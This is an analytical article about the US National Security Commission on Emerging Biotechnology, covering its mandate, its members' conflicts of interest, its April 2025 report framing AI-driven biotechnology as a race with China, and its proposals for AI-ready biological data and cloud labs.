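# The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and its treatment of artificial intelligence

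## The commission, its mandate and its final report

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a temporary advisory body in the US legislative branch. Congress created it through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2022, an annual defense policy law, to study what new biotechnology means for national security. The commission defines biotechnology as the design and engineering of biological systems, which includes gene therapies, drought-resistant crops, and microbes that make fuel or plastics. Its main product is its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, published in April 2025. The report presents artificial intelligence mainly as something that speeds up biotechnology and so turns it into a race with China. It gives much less space to the risk that the same tools could help someone cause harm.

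### What Congress asked for

Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the new commission the most consequential technology provision in the NDAA when the act passed in December 2021, in CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021). The provision is section 1091, which the commission's website reproduces as Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023). Section 1091 ties the commission's purpose to the "current and future missions and activities of the Department of Defense". It then lists twelve matters for the commission to consider, most of which concern strength: global competitiveness, technological advantage, research money, workforce and data sharing.

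A few of the twelve items concern risk and restraint, usually in military uses. Congress asked the commission to consider the risks of "military employment" of biotechnology, the ethical, legal, social and environmental aspects of defense applications, ways to manage a fast-changing technology, and international standards that would include "digital biosecurity". It did not ask about accidents in civilian laboratories or private individuals misusing AI models, and the section does not mention artificial intelligence at all. The commission covered AI under the phrase "associated technologies" and on its members' own judgement. The law directed the commission more towards competition than harm, but the last item on the list allowed any other matter relevant to national security, which left it free to spend more time on harm.

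The commission has only advisory powers and reports to the congressional defense committees and the President. The Secretary of Defense appoints a liaison officer to it and may provide it with staff, money and office services without reimbursement.

The commission's closing date has moved. Congress first allowed two years for the final report and ordered the commission to close 18 months after delivering it. The reporting deadline was already three years by 2024, when a House bill, BillSponsor's *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act*, proposed adding six months and fixing the closing date at 31 December 2026. The commissioners still wrote in the final report that they would dissolve 18 months after publication, which would have meant October 2026, but NSCEB's *About the Commissioners* gives December 2026. The later date fits with the commission having published a paper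 on biological fertilizers on 15 October 2026, as reported in Legal 500's *NSCEB Publishes Paper On How Biotechnology Can Secure America's Fertilizer Supply* (2026).

### The members and their ties to industry

Section 1091 provides for twelve commissioners. The chair and the senior minority member of the Senate Armed Services Committee each chose one sitting senator and one person from outside Congress. Their House counterparts each chose one representative and one person from outside Congress. The party leaders of the two chambers chose the other four. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that the last four commissioners, along with the chair and vice chair, were named nine months after the first eight. Under the original text, the right to fill a seat lapsed after 45 days, but the 2024 bill contained a clause to make late appointments valid.

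Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, chairs the commission. The vice chair, Michelle Rozo, is a molecular biologist who oversaw biotechnology research at the Pentagon and then worked on the subject at the National Security Council, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Armed Services Committees Leadership Announces Chair and Vice Chair Selections*. She later joined In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies. The other legislators are Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, and Representative Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, comes from industry, as does Alexander Titus, who was an executive at the gene-editing company Colossal when he joined. The remaining four are Angela Belcher, a biological engineer at MIT; Dawn Meyerriecks, formerly of the CIA; Dov Zakheim,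 a former Pentagon comptroller; and Paul Arcangeli, a former staff director of the House Armed Services Committee.

The twelfth commissioner was Jason Kelly, co-founder and chief executive of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that engineers cells for customers in the drug, food, chemical and energy industries. Kelly chaired the commission until September 2024, and his appointment drew immediate criticism. He kept his job and a 6% stake in Ginkgo, then worth more than $100 million, according to *Ginkgo CEO chairs biotech commission, Medtronic overuse, & what's a 'free' vaccine?* (2023), published by the health news outlet STAT. An ethics lawyer told STAT that this was "not an independent commission". Schmidt held stakes in several biotechnology companies through a venture firm and did not have to sell them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Former Google CEO to serve on federal biotech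 commission*. *Biotech commission accused of conflicts of interest* (2023), a news item in the journal *Nature Biotechnology*, described a wider worry that executives and investors would shape defense spending without a conflict of interest policy.

The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ginkgo Chief Jason Kelly is Chairing a Federal Biotech Advisory Group* reprints a response to concerns about conflicts of interest from John Pelissero, a scholar of government ethics at the center. Most such commissions advise the executive branch, he said, where regulators can act on advice immediately. This one advises Congress, which moves slowly, so its members have less direct influence on policy, and Congress has good reason to want people who know the industry. The statute also offers some protection against conflicts. Commissioners may accept services and property for the commission's work but not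 money, they must avoid even the appearance of a conflict over such gifts, and they are subject to the ethics rules for congressional employees.

Later events support Pelissero's argument about distance less than his argument about expertise. He thought members might wait years to learn whether Congress had listened. The commission sent proposals to Congress in May 2024, and some were law by December, according to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024). None of this is evidence that a company steered a particular recommendation. Kelly testified to a House committee in March 2024 expressly as head of Ginkgo, not as chair, and he left seven months before the final report came out. When Young replaced him, Kelly said he was returning to give Ginkgo his full attention, according to NSCEB's *National Security Commission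 on Emerging Biotechnology Selects Senator Todd Young as Chair* (2024).

Congress had used the same design before. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which worked from 2018 to 2021, was also created by a defense authorization act. Schmidt chaired it, and the former Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work was vice chair. Its fifteen members were to advise on the security implications of AI and on how to keep US dominance in a competitive market, according to Nextgov's *Former Google Chief to Chair Government Artificial Intelligence Advisory Group* (2019). The chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services were members. The commission also faced a similar dispute over conflicts of interest. CNBC found that Schmidt had made several direct investments in AI start-ups while he was chairman, but found no sign that he broke any rule, as reported in Newsio's *Fmr. Google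 CEO raises ethics concerns over conflict of interest* (2022). According to EPIC, a privacy group, the government withheld his entire 38-page disclosure of financial conflicts. Unlike the AI commission, the biotechnology commission has four legislators among its members who can introduce its proposals as bills themselves, which has since mattered a good deal.

### The report of April 2025

The commissioners and their staff did their research between April 2023 and February 2025. They consulted more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries and visited laboratories, farms, factories and military bases. The commissioners agreed unanimously on the text of the report, which also has a classified annex. They concluded that China is pulling ahead in parts of the field and that the United States has about three years to respond. Their two-track strategy is to "make America innovate faster, and slow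 China down". Their main recommendation is that the federal government spend at least $15 billion over five years to attract much more private capital into the sector.

The report's six chapters, which the commission calls pillars, contain 49 recommendations to Congress. The commissioners wrote that Congress "must" act on the 18 top priorities and "should" act on the other 31.

| Pillar | Recommendations | Of these, "must" | An example of a "must" |
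|---|---|---|---|
| 1. National priority | 3 | 1 | A National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President |
| 2. Private sector | 13 | 6 | An Independence Investment Fund for technology start-ups |
| 3. Defense | 10 | 3 | Commercial plants that make biological products for the military |
| 4. Innovation | 9 | 4 | A Web of Biological Data, a single point of entry to high-quality data for researchers |
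| 5. Workforce | 7 | 3 | Biotechnology training for federal employees |
| 6. Allies and partners | 7 | 1 | Biotechnology projects in a State Department technology fund |

The commissioners list four "principles for action" before the pillars. The first three are that the United States should promote its own innovation, be the partner other countries choose, and protect its industry with national security tools. The fourth is to work with the international community, "including China where prudent", on best practices and standards for biosafety and biosecurity, to prevent misuse "whether deliberate or accidental". The commissioners reason that stronger standards could help against future biological threats wherever they come from.

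The recommendations only weakly reflect this last principle. Five of the 49 name China, each time as the target of a restriction or a trade investigation. One recommendation, 4.4a, deals mainly with preventing harm, though it is among the 18 priorities. Under it, Congress must direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible" research. Two others address the subject indirectly, one through ethical principles for military use and the other through international norms.

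The commissioners had a reason for giving biological threats few headings of their own. They wanted to stay within biotechnology, and biological threats exist without it. For the full range of such threats, they pointed to a Pentagon review and to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a separate, privately funded group of former policymakers. They also argued that their other proposals would help with defense, since better data and more factories make it easier to produce medicines against an outbreak. This reasoning is reasonable for natural disease and old-fashioned weapons, but it explains less about risks from new biotechnology and AI, which fall squarely within the commission's own scope. The commissioners also interpreted that scope loosely elsewhere, defining national security to include economic competitiveness, health, food and energy.

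### AI and biology: the basic terms

The commission's shorthand for the use of AI in biology and biotechnology is AIxBio. The term covers two kinds of model. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text and answer in text. They can explain a laboratory method or help find the mistake in a failed experiment. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as gene sequences or protein structures, and produce predictions or designs.

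The commission's favourite example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Shape matters because most medicines work by fitting a particular protein. Two of AlphaFold's makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who used computers to design proteins with new functions. The commissioners stress that this work depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that researchers built over decades, mostly one at a time and under strict quality rules.

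One worry is that a language model may let more people carry out a difficult procedure, and another is that a design tool may let a skilled team make something that does not exist in nature. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense judged in 2026, in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, that language models can give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen, and that design tools can produce new proteins and predict how a genetic change will affect an organism.

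Specialists call such technology dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Biosafety is the prevention of accidental harm from biological work, such as using air filters to stop an infection from escaping a laboratory. Biosecurity is the prevention of theft, misuse or deliberate release, through measures such as locked freezers. A good laboratory needs both, and officials often mention them together.

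Gene synthesis is the manufacture of DNA from a written sequence. Customers can order DNA from a company or print short strands on their own machine, which the commission notes costs tens of thousands of dollars. Vaccine developers and crop scientists use gene synthesis every day, and someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus might use it too. Biosecurity specialists pay particular attention to this step because a design on a computer does no physical harm until someone makes the molecule. In gene synthesis screening, the maker checks what a customer has ordered and who the customer is.

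### How the commission's advice becomes law

A member of Congress has to introduce the commission's proposals, and can do so as standalone bills. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), legislators introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act soon after the report came out. The act would set up the coordination office from the first pillar. In September 2026, Young, Bice and Khanna were among the sponsors of two bills to protect biotechnology and biological data as critical infrastructure, another of the report's priorities, according to the National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*.

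Most bills never become law, however, so legislators try to attach their proposals to the NDAA, which passes every year. The armed services committees of the House and the Senate each write a version, the two chambers settle the differences, and the President signs the result. The leaders of these committees picked eight of the twelve commissioners, so the commission starts with allies there. The NDAA best suits proposals about the Pentagon, but it can include others. The act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, includes the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal dealings with certain foreign biotechnology companies.

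An authorization also does not provide money, which Congress grants in separate appropriations laws. McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* explains that the 2026 act orders the Pentagon to open a Biotechnology Management Office but provides no new funding stream for it. In June 2026, Young said policymakers had acted on more than half of the recommendations, according to IANS's *China outpacing US in biotech race*, but his count includes steps well short of a finished program. The next bill that could carry the recommendations is the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, and the two chambers still had to agree on one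 text.

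## The argument that AI makes biotechnology a race with China

The commissioners set out their case for urgency in the executive summary and introduction of the April 2025 report. As a chain of claims, it runs like this:

1. AI is turning biology from a field of discovery into a field of design.
2. This will bring a "ChatGPT moment" for biotechnology, a sudden jump in what people can do with it.
3. The country that gets there first will keep its lead for good.
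4. China is closing the gap with the United States and has already passed it in some areas.
5. The United States has about three years to respond.
6. It must therefore innovate faster and slow China down.

Most of the evidence in the report concerns China's progress. The report gives very little evidence that a lead would be permanent, although its case for urgency depends on this. If a country that falls behind can catch up at a tolerable cost, then losing ground to China is an ordinary problem of industrial policy with no particular deadline.

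### From discovery to design

NSCEB compares biology today with chemistry in the 1880s, when chemical engineering produced plastics and synthetic fibers, and with physics in the 1940s, when theory led to the atomic bomb and the semiconductor. Its main example is AlphaFold, which scientists have used, along with similar tools, to predict hundreds of millions of protein structures. The commissioners write that work that once took months or years now takes a weekend.

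That is good evidence that AI speeds up research. But AlphaFold predicts proteins' shapes. Designing a protein to do a particular job is a different task, and designing a whole cell is harder still. NSCEB's *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America’s Future?*, the introduction to the report, acknowledges this difficulty. It says that the human genome has some 20,000 genes, that the same DNA works differently in hundreds of cell types, and that biology is "not yet fully engineerable". The commissioners predict that people will program cells as they program computers, but they don't say when.

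The report's closest example of a finished design is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly lung disease. The commissioners write that Insilico Medicine, a company with research facilities in Hong Kong, announced in 2023 that it had produced the first fully AI-generated drug. Their endnote cites an article in WIRED and a February 2022 page on Insilico's own website about a compound that entered Phase 1 trials 30 months after the project began. Phase 1 is the first round of tests in people and mainly checks safety. Reaching it in 30 months is impressive but doesn't show whether the drug works. The commission itself later cited estimates that up to 90% of drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market, as reported in Infobae's *El plan de China para dominar los medicamentos del futuro* (2026).

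The commissioners cite BioMap as their example of Chinese strength in the field. The company, founded by the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Baidu, announced the first life science model with more than 100 billion parameters, the internal numbers that a model adjusts during training. BioMap itself called the model the largest of its kind, but a larger model does not necessarily design better proteins. The company also has an office in Palo Alto, California, so it is an imperfect example of a purely national lead.

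### The "ChatGPT moment"

The commissioners never say what event would count as biotechnology's ChatGPT moment. They come closest when they write that using a computer once required coding skills but no longer does, and that people will soon engineer biology just as easily. As evidence, they cite the price of sequencing a human genome, which fell from hundreds of millions of dollars in the early 2000s to less than $1,000 today.

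Falling prices are consistent with either gradual change or a sudden jump, and the forecasts in the executive summary are mostly gradual. NSCEB expects biological manufacturing to bring the production of critical chemicals back to the United States by 2035, precise personal health sensors to arrive in the 2040s, and microbes to be used for mining on the moon and Mars in the 2050s. Biotechnology products also take longer to reach users than a chatbot, which is available as soon as the company releases it. A new drug needs years of trials, and a new material needs a factory. AI can shorten the design stage without doing much to speed up the later steps.

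ChatGPT is also an odd precedent for a lasting lead. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and competitors, including Baidu, had their own chatbots within months.

### Whether the first country would keep its lead

The commissioners write that if China gets there first, "no matter how fast we run, we will never catch ...". Elsewhere in the same summary they say, more cautiously, that the United States "may" never catch up. They do not explain what would prevent it from catching up, but the report and the commission's later papers contain material for several explanations.

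Data could make a lead last if the leader's models produced results that improved its next models, and if nobody else could get comparable data. China's 2020 biosecurity law requires companies to share certain biological data with a national bank, and the commissioners fear that officials could interpret it to cover all clinical trial data. At present, though, China seems to depend on American data. NSCEB's June 2026 analysis, *U.S. vs. China*, cites in an endnote a Bloomberg article's estimate that up to 80% of China's life science research relies on American datasets. China made its gains while relying on that data, so better data did not protect the leader. Data may matter more from now on, since Washington has restricted Chinese scientists' access and China is building its own collections.

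Patents are a weaker barrier because they expire and their owners license them. According to *How China's Biotech Is Changing Global Ecosystems* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2025), Western drug companies will soon lose patents worth $250 billion. Buying rights to Chinese drugs is one way to make up for the loss.

Manufacturing is a better candidate. The commissioners cite a 2024 survey by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's lobby, in which 79 percent of US biopharmaceutical companies depended on Chinese contractors, chiefly WuXi AppTec, which makes drugs and ingredients for other companies. The survey counted firms with at least one contract with a Chinese manufacturer, according to BioSpace's *Amid Trade Tensions, Commission Warns China is ‘Dangerously Close’ to Overtaking US*. A company with one Chinese contract out of twenty therefore counts the same as a company that makes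 everything in China. The executive summary includes this qualification ("at least some component"), but the introduction omits it and calls the American industry "utterly reliant" on WuXi AppTec. BioSpace reports that firms would need up to eight years to change manufacturers, which is a better sign of how much they depend on China.

The report opens with a scenario based on this dependence, which the commissioners label as fiction and which does not involve AI. Researchers in Shanghai develop a drug that in effect ends cancer, and Americans use it for years. Then a crisis over Taiwan breaks out, Beijing keeps the drug for itself, and American crowds demand that their government abandon the island. American companies "scramble to reconstitute production", so even in this scenario the United States can hope to make the drug itself, though it loses time at a terrible moment.

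The real precedent they offer is China's decision in late 2024 to cut off gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. They quote a US government estimate that a complete cutoff could cost $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent of the American economy. A cutoff of medicines would be more serious than that figure suggests. In *New alarm over China controlling drug supply chains* (Bettelheim 2026), Marta Wosińska of the Brookings Institution points out that a chip shortage may delay a new car, but a drug shortage delays treatment for seizures or infections. This is a strong argument for stockpiles and second suppliers, but it does not show that a country that falls behind in biotechnology stays behind.

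NSCEB's *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), a staff paper that does not necessarily state the commission's official position, makes the fullest case for a lasting lead. It describes a flywheel in which profits from new drugs pay for laboratories, attract talented people and finance the next inventions, first in medicine and then in farming and manufacturing, until the lead may become "unsurmountable". The mechanism is plausible, but the United States has had this flywheel for decades, with American consumers supplying most of the profits, and China caught up during that time.

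The commissioners' historical examples are also evidence that a country can regain a lead it has lost. The United States flew the first airplane, fell behind in military aviation before the First World War, and benefited from airpower in the Second. It invented the computer chip, nearly lost the ability to make the most advanced ones, and then, by the commissioners' account, became a global hub again after Congress passed a large subsidy law in 2022. A defender of the commission could fairly reply that the recovery in chips was very expensive and that China still struggles to make advanced chips at scale. The commissioners say they want to act now to avoid a bill of that size later, which is a sensible argument but a much weaker claim than "never".

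Biotechnology also spreads more easily than chipmaking. The commissioners describe an industry in which small firms regularly make the breakthroughs and "important technologies" are "dispersed across the world". DeepMind released AlphaFold in 2021 and published the method in *Nature*, where Chinese scientists could read it too. If biology becomes as easy to engineer as a computer is to use, on machines that cost tens of thousands of dollars, many countries will be able to do it. So if AI makes biology easy enough to produce the commissioners' sudden jump, the resulting ability will be hard to keep scarce, as their lasting lead requires. Factories, hospital networks for trials, and experienced staff could stay scarce, because AI does not make them easy to get.

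In October 2026, however, China proposed export controls on several new biopharmaceutical technologies, including companies' proprietary drug discovery platforms, Infobae reported. The rules were not final a month later. If Beijing enforces them strictly, Western firms will learn less from Chinese partners. The proposal is probably the best recent evidence for the commission's argument.

The passage on soldiers deserves the least attention. The commissioners warn of "genetically enhanced PLA super-soldiers with fused human and artificial intelligence" (the PLA is China's army). As evidence they cite Chinese research on the genetics of intelligence, official talk of "population improvement", plans to team soldiers with machines, and the Chinese scientist who produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. But he meant his edits to make the children resistant to infection, and China briefly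 imprisoned him. A child born from an edited embryo in 2027 would turn 18 in 2045, so the prospect of such soldiers cannot justify a three-year deadline.

### How close China is

The commissioners' claims about China's progress are better supported, although some of their most striking numbers measure less than they seem to. In the executive summary, they write that China's biopharmaceutical research spending rose 400-fold over a decade. They give no starting amount there, and they do not say whether the money is public or private. Spending would have to grow about 82% a year for ten years to rise that much, which is conceivable only from a tiny base. By comparison, China's pharmaceutical output has grown by 94% since 2015, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank that shares much of the commission's alarm. The commissioners also write in the introduction that China filed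 22% of "all international patents" in 2019, but that figure covers every field of technology.

Another popular measure is licensing deals, in which a company buys the right to develop or sell another company's drug. NSCEB staff count only deals with at least $50 million paid up front. Chinese companies accounted for 5% of these in 2022 and 42% in the first quarter of 2025, which the staff call a rise "from near irrelevance to dominance", though the later figure covers only three months and is not a majority. The trend has continued. Gimenez testified to a House committee on China that the total value of Chinese companies' licensing deals with foreign companies rose from about $13.9 billion in 2021 to $137.7 billion in 2025. Lee, in *The next tech war?*, cites official Chinese figures showing a record $60 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Such totals usually include payments that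 the buyer owes only if the drug succeeds.

The boom is partly a sign of weakness. Groenewegen-Lau of MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, explains that many Chinese firms sell their drugs abroad because venture funding at home has dried up. A company with enough money might prefer to develop a promising drug itself and keep the profits.

Which country leads depends on the stage of the work:

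| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited papers in synthetic biology, 2023 | 60% | 7% | NSCEB |
| Clinical trials, 2025 | about 7,700 | about 6,200 | Gimenez |
| Trials of the most innovative drugs, 2025 | 30% | 33% | ITIF |
| Share of the global biotechnology market | 4.8% | 35% | Groenewegen-Lau |

China is ahead in one branch of research and in the number of trials, about level in trials of the most innovative drugs, and far behind in sales. Drugs take many years to develop, so today's sales partly reflect the research of a decade ago, and the American share could shrink substantially. The analytics firm PitchBook judges that China has "gained the lead" in producing promising early drug candidates and will probably keep it, BioPharma Dive reported. The commission's staff also cite a projection that Chinese drugs will make up 35% of US approvals by 2040.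 According to Axios, the projection comes from the bank Morgan Stanley, and the share is now about 5%. ITIF's *Comments to USITC Regarding State Support and Pricing Practices* (July 2026) still described the United States as the world leader in biotechnology, with the largest share of global output.

The sources differ more over what Beijing wants. The commissioners write that China means to use biotechnology to gain "global economic and military supremacy". MERICS says the main aim of China's 2022 bioeconomy plan is independence in science and technology, as foreign governments increasingly contest cooperation. A government could hold both aims, but a country seeking independence is a different kind of rival from one seeking to dominate others.

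### The commission's analyses of 2026

In June 2026 the commission compared the two governments on national strategy, regulation, infrastructure, investment and data. The comparison is fair as a criticism of American slowness. Its American entries are mostly bills that Congress has not passed, while the Chinese ones are mostly plans and programs under way. On infrastructure, for example, Congress gave $400 million over two years to BioMADE, a network of pilot factories that has announced three sites and opened none. In 2025 China announced partnerships with 43 companies to build such plants across the country.

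The commission also claims that China is "actively running the NSCEB's playbook", but the dates do not fit. By the commission's own account, China has prioritized biotechnology for 20 years, reformed its drug rules in the 2010s, founded a national gene bank a decade ago, and published a list of 32 molecules for biological manufacturing in 2023. All of this came before the April 2025 report. More accurately, the commission recommends some of what China was already doing. The comparison also covers plans more than results. China's state-backed investment funds had set targets of over $1.5 trillion by 2021, but the commission admits in an endnote that many of them fail because of cautious partners and illicit use of the money.

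Another endnote discusses Military-Civil Fusion, China's policy of linking civilian research to defense. The commission concludes from this policy that any Chinese advance in biotechnology is "directly enhancing" the country's military strength. In the press release for the same analysis, NSCEB (2026) says only that such advances "have the potential to" do so. Under the stronger wording, even a Chinese arthritis drug would count as a military gain, and no cooperation with China on biotechnology could be harmless.

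In November the commission turned to licensing. Its staff examined 57 deals that the 15 highest-earning drugmakers operating in the United States made with 42 Chinese companies between January 2023 and October 2026. They found that upfront payments were rising and that buyers increasingly signed before a drug had entered human trials. According to Infobae, the commission describes a progression in which a company licenses one drug, then several, and then shares development and sales with its Chinese partner. Along the way the partner learns how to run international trials, satisfy foreign regulators and sell abroad. The commission says that Chinese carmakers, chipmakers and chemical firms learned from foreign partners in the same way before they became competitors. A Chinese plan from September 2026 aims for the country to invent 25% of the world's new drugs, which the commission says could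 allow it to "corner the sector" (Gardner, 2026, *China could 'corner' biopharma sector with new plan, US panel warns*).

The deals are evidence that large drugmakers trust Chinese science. They are weaker evidence for the commission's further claim, reported by Bettelheim, that the deals divert American capital from American innovation. A sample that includes only deals with Chinese firms cannot show where the money would otherwise have gone. Each deal also gives a Western company rights to a Chinese invention, along with much of the risk that it fails, and such transfers are one way a country's lead shrinks.

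AI plays a small part in these later papers. The staff paper of December 2025 attributes China's rise to faster trial approvals, state-backed venture funds, and industrial districts that put laboratories next to factories, and it does not mention AI. The June analysis presents AI mainly as a reason to collect biological data. The competition that the commission documents best would exist without AI, and the belief that AI will soon make its outcome irreversible is based on the passages from 2025.

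### The three years, and what follows from them

The commissioners present the three-year period as a conclusion from two years of research and consultation, but they give no calculation. Others who share their fear give a longer period. According to Crowley, the head of BIO, more than half of respondents to a survey by the investment bank TD Cowen expected China to pass the United States in developing medicines within six years. The commission's three years end in April 2028, counted from the report's publication. In December 2025 NSCEB staff wrote that the window was closing "far faster than anticipated", but they set no new date and named no event that would show it had closed. They also wrote that the United States could still "regain" leadership where it had lost it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a permanent lead.

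The two halves of the strategy need different arguments, and the case for faster American innovation hardly depends on a race with China. Federal research spending has fallen from nearly 2 percent of GDP in the 1960s to 0.6 percent, small companies struggle to finance their first factory, and the commissioners say the trouble is "us tripping over our own shoelaces". Chinese policy did not cause the canceled grants and budget cuts that, according to BioSpace's *China poses increasing security risk as US biotech innovation edge erodes*, have crippled dozens of research programs since the report came out.

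The case for slowing China down also requires that restrictions hurt China more than the United States and that the loss of Chinese medicines be worth it. An essay published by CIRSD, an international affairs institute, predicts that China's rise will make drugs more affordable worldwide but also create new dependencies. A lawyer quoted in *Proposed US curbs force rethink of China biotech deals* (2026) thinks the proposed American limits on investment would, as a side effect, give European companies an edge in competing for Chinese drugs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pharma Choke Point* accepts that China is able and willing to use medicines as a weapon, but warns that industrial policy can raise costs, provoke retaliation, or push China to replace foreign products faster.

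ChinaTalk's *A Biotech Strategy Toolkit* welcomes the report's attention to biotechnology but objects that the commissioners use "biotech" without separating research from regulation or medicines from farming, and that they mention China throughout without analyzing it enough. The distinction between fields matters because a country can lead in cancer drugs without leading in seeds or fuels. The staff's flywheel partly answers this objection, since it describes how success in medicine could pay for the other fields.

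The commission has answered some of the other objections. In response to the argument that Western firms can also profit from China's faster trials, its staff say that few do, since multinational companies ran only 14.3% of trials in China in 2024, although that share has grown since 2019. The commissioners agree that export controls should be "surgical and nimble" because the industry is scattered, and they want the government to be willing to amend any controls that risk setting back American leadership in biotechnology. They want broader limits on investment and suppliers, where they see less risk to American industry.

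## Biological data and automated laboratories for AI

The commission's plan for faster American innovation relies heavily on data for training biological design tools. The commissioners believe that American laboratories have produced plenty of data but stored too little of it in a form a model can use. The commission asks Congress for about $2 billion over five years to collect, standardize and share biological data, and another $6.7 billion for research centers and "grand challenges". Together these make up 58% of the funding the report requests.

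| Recommendation | Who would run it | What goes in | What comes out | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1a Web of Biological Data | Department of Energy, through one national laboratory | Data from federally funded research, later from other sources | A single point of entry for researchers, with tools for analysis | $700 million |
| 4.1b Data standards | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Existing standards, advice from industry and scientists | A definition of "AI-ready" data and rules for federally funded research | $890 million |
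| 4.1c Sequencing Public Lands | Department of the Interior | Samples of plants, animals, fungi and microbes | A database of genomes | $355 million |
| 4.1d Cloud labs | National Science Foundation | Experiments that scientists program from a distance | Large sets of uniform results | $80 million |
| 4.3a Centers for Biotechnology | Department of Energy, at six national laboratories | Projects from government, universities and companies | Access to supercomputers and costly instruments | $1.2 billion |
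| 4.3b Challenge: make biology predictable | White House coordination, no lead agency chosen | Competing research teams | Methods for engineering cells reliably | $5 billion |
| 4.3c Challenge: make scale-up predictable | Four agencies, given as examples | Research on microbes, raw materials and equipment | Cheaper and faster routes from laboratory to factory | $490 million |

### How the Protein Data Bank made AlphaFold possible

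The commissioners' main evidence for spending this much on data is AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, and their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into. It is cheap to read the order but slow to measure the shape. Each entry in the Protein Data Bank pairs a sequence with a measured shape, so a model can use these examples to learn to predict one from the other.

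The commissioners credit in particular the bank's rules that each submission must include detailed metadata, meaning information about how and when someone produced the data, and must meet requirements on quality measures. DeepMind's 2021 paper in *Nature* shows how useful these rules are. Its researchers trained AlphaFold on structures that the bank had released by April 2018 and tested it on later ones, so the model couldn't score well by memorizing the answers. They also used each entry's recorded resolution, a measure of how sharp the picture is, to drop the blurriest structures. Without dates and resolutions in a standard format, they would have had to check well over 100,000 entries in some other way.

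AlphaFold is an unusually favorable example, though. Many proteins have one main shape, and scientists agree on how to record it. The amount of a chemical that a microbe makes depends on its food, the temperature and the tank, so two careful laboratories can correctly report different amounts. Good metadata will help but won't make the problem as simple as it is for protein shapes. AlphaFold also learned from huge collections of protein sequences whose shapes nobody had measured.

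The Protein Data Bank is also free for anyone to use, including DeepMind in London. The commissioners want the government to treat biological data as a "strategic resource" and control access to it, but their best example of how useful such data can be comes from a collection with no access controls.

### What "AI-ready" means

Suppose a laboratory tests 500 versions of an enzyme and publishes a chart of the ten best. A scientist can use the chart to choose an enzyme, but a model can learn little from it because it leaves out the 490 failures, as well as the temperature and units needed to compare the ten successes with another laboratory's results. An AI-ready version would include all 500 results, the conditions of each test, the control samples and the instrument's original readings.

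Under the commission's minimum definition, AI-ready data must include controls and raw measurements, have machine-readable metadata, and convert to a common scale so that researchers can combine datasets. Other programs must be able to fetch the data within a year of collection, and the format must work with the Web of Biological Data. NIST would spend two years writing the definition and testing whether it puts too much work on researchers, then three years implementing the requirement. The requirement would apply only to large datasets, and agencies could grant exemptions.

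The commissioners want to enforce the requirement through the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal contracts, but universities get most of their federal research money as grants. Under the bill that would carry out the recommendation, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026), or S. 4069, NIST would also set data policies for each agency that funds the research, and these could apply to grants. The sponsors also mention "negative data", meaning results that fail to support a hypothesis but still add to knowledge, such as the 490 failed enzymes.

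The report's funding table puts the cost of the standards at $890 million, but an appendix puts it at $640 million, made up of $20 million a year for two years and $200 million a year for three. The commissioners do not explain the difference. With the lower figure, the report's recommendations would cost $14.9 billion in total, slightly below the $15 billion that the commissioners call a minimum.

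### Collecting the data

The Web of Biological Data is meant to make scattered collections of data easier to combine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs one of the world's most comprehensive genomic databases, but spreads it over several systems that were not designed to work together. A program at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has excellent but narrow microbial data. A researcher who wants to combine such sources has to find, clean and match the data by hand, and the commissioners write that answering a single question might take months. The Web would connect to existing databases and store some data itself. After two years of building and testing, its managers would start connecting it to all biological data from federally funded sources.

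Sequencing Public Lands would add new data, mostly from species that few scientists have studied. Interior would choose five national parks through a competition, add twenty more, and then expand to other federal land. The commissioners hope to learn, for example, how organisms survive in Yellowstone's hot springs. One Yellowstone microbe has already proved useful, as the source of the heat-resistant enzyme originally used in the standard laboratory method for copying DNA.

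But a genome sequence doesn't show what most of the genes do, so a thousand new genomes are less like the Protein Data Bank than they might seem. Finding out what the genes do takes experiments, which the cloud labs are meant to run. A cloud lab is a physical laboratory with robots that scientists program and control remotely, usually for a fee. A self-driving laboratory also has software that chooses the next experiment based on the last result. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), such laboratories can work with little or no active human participation.

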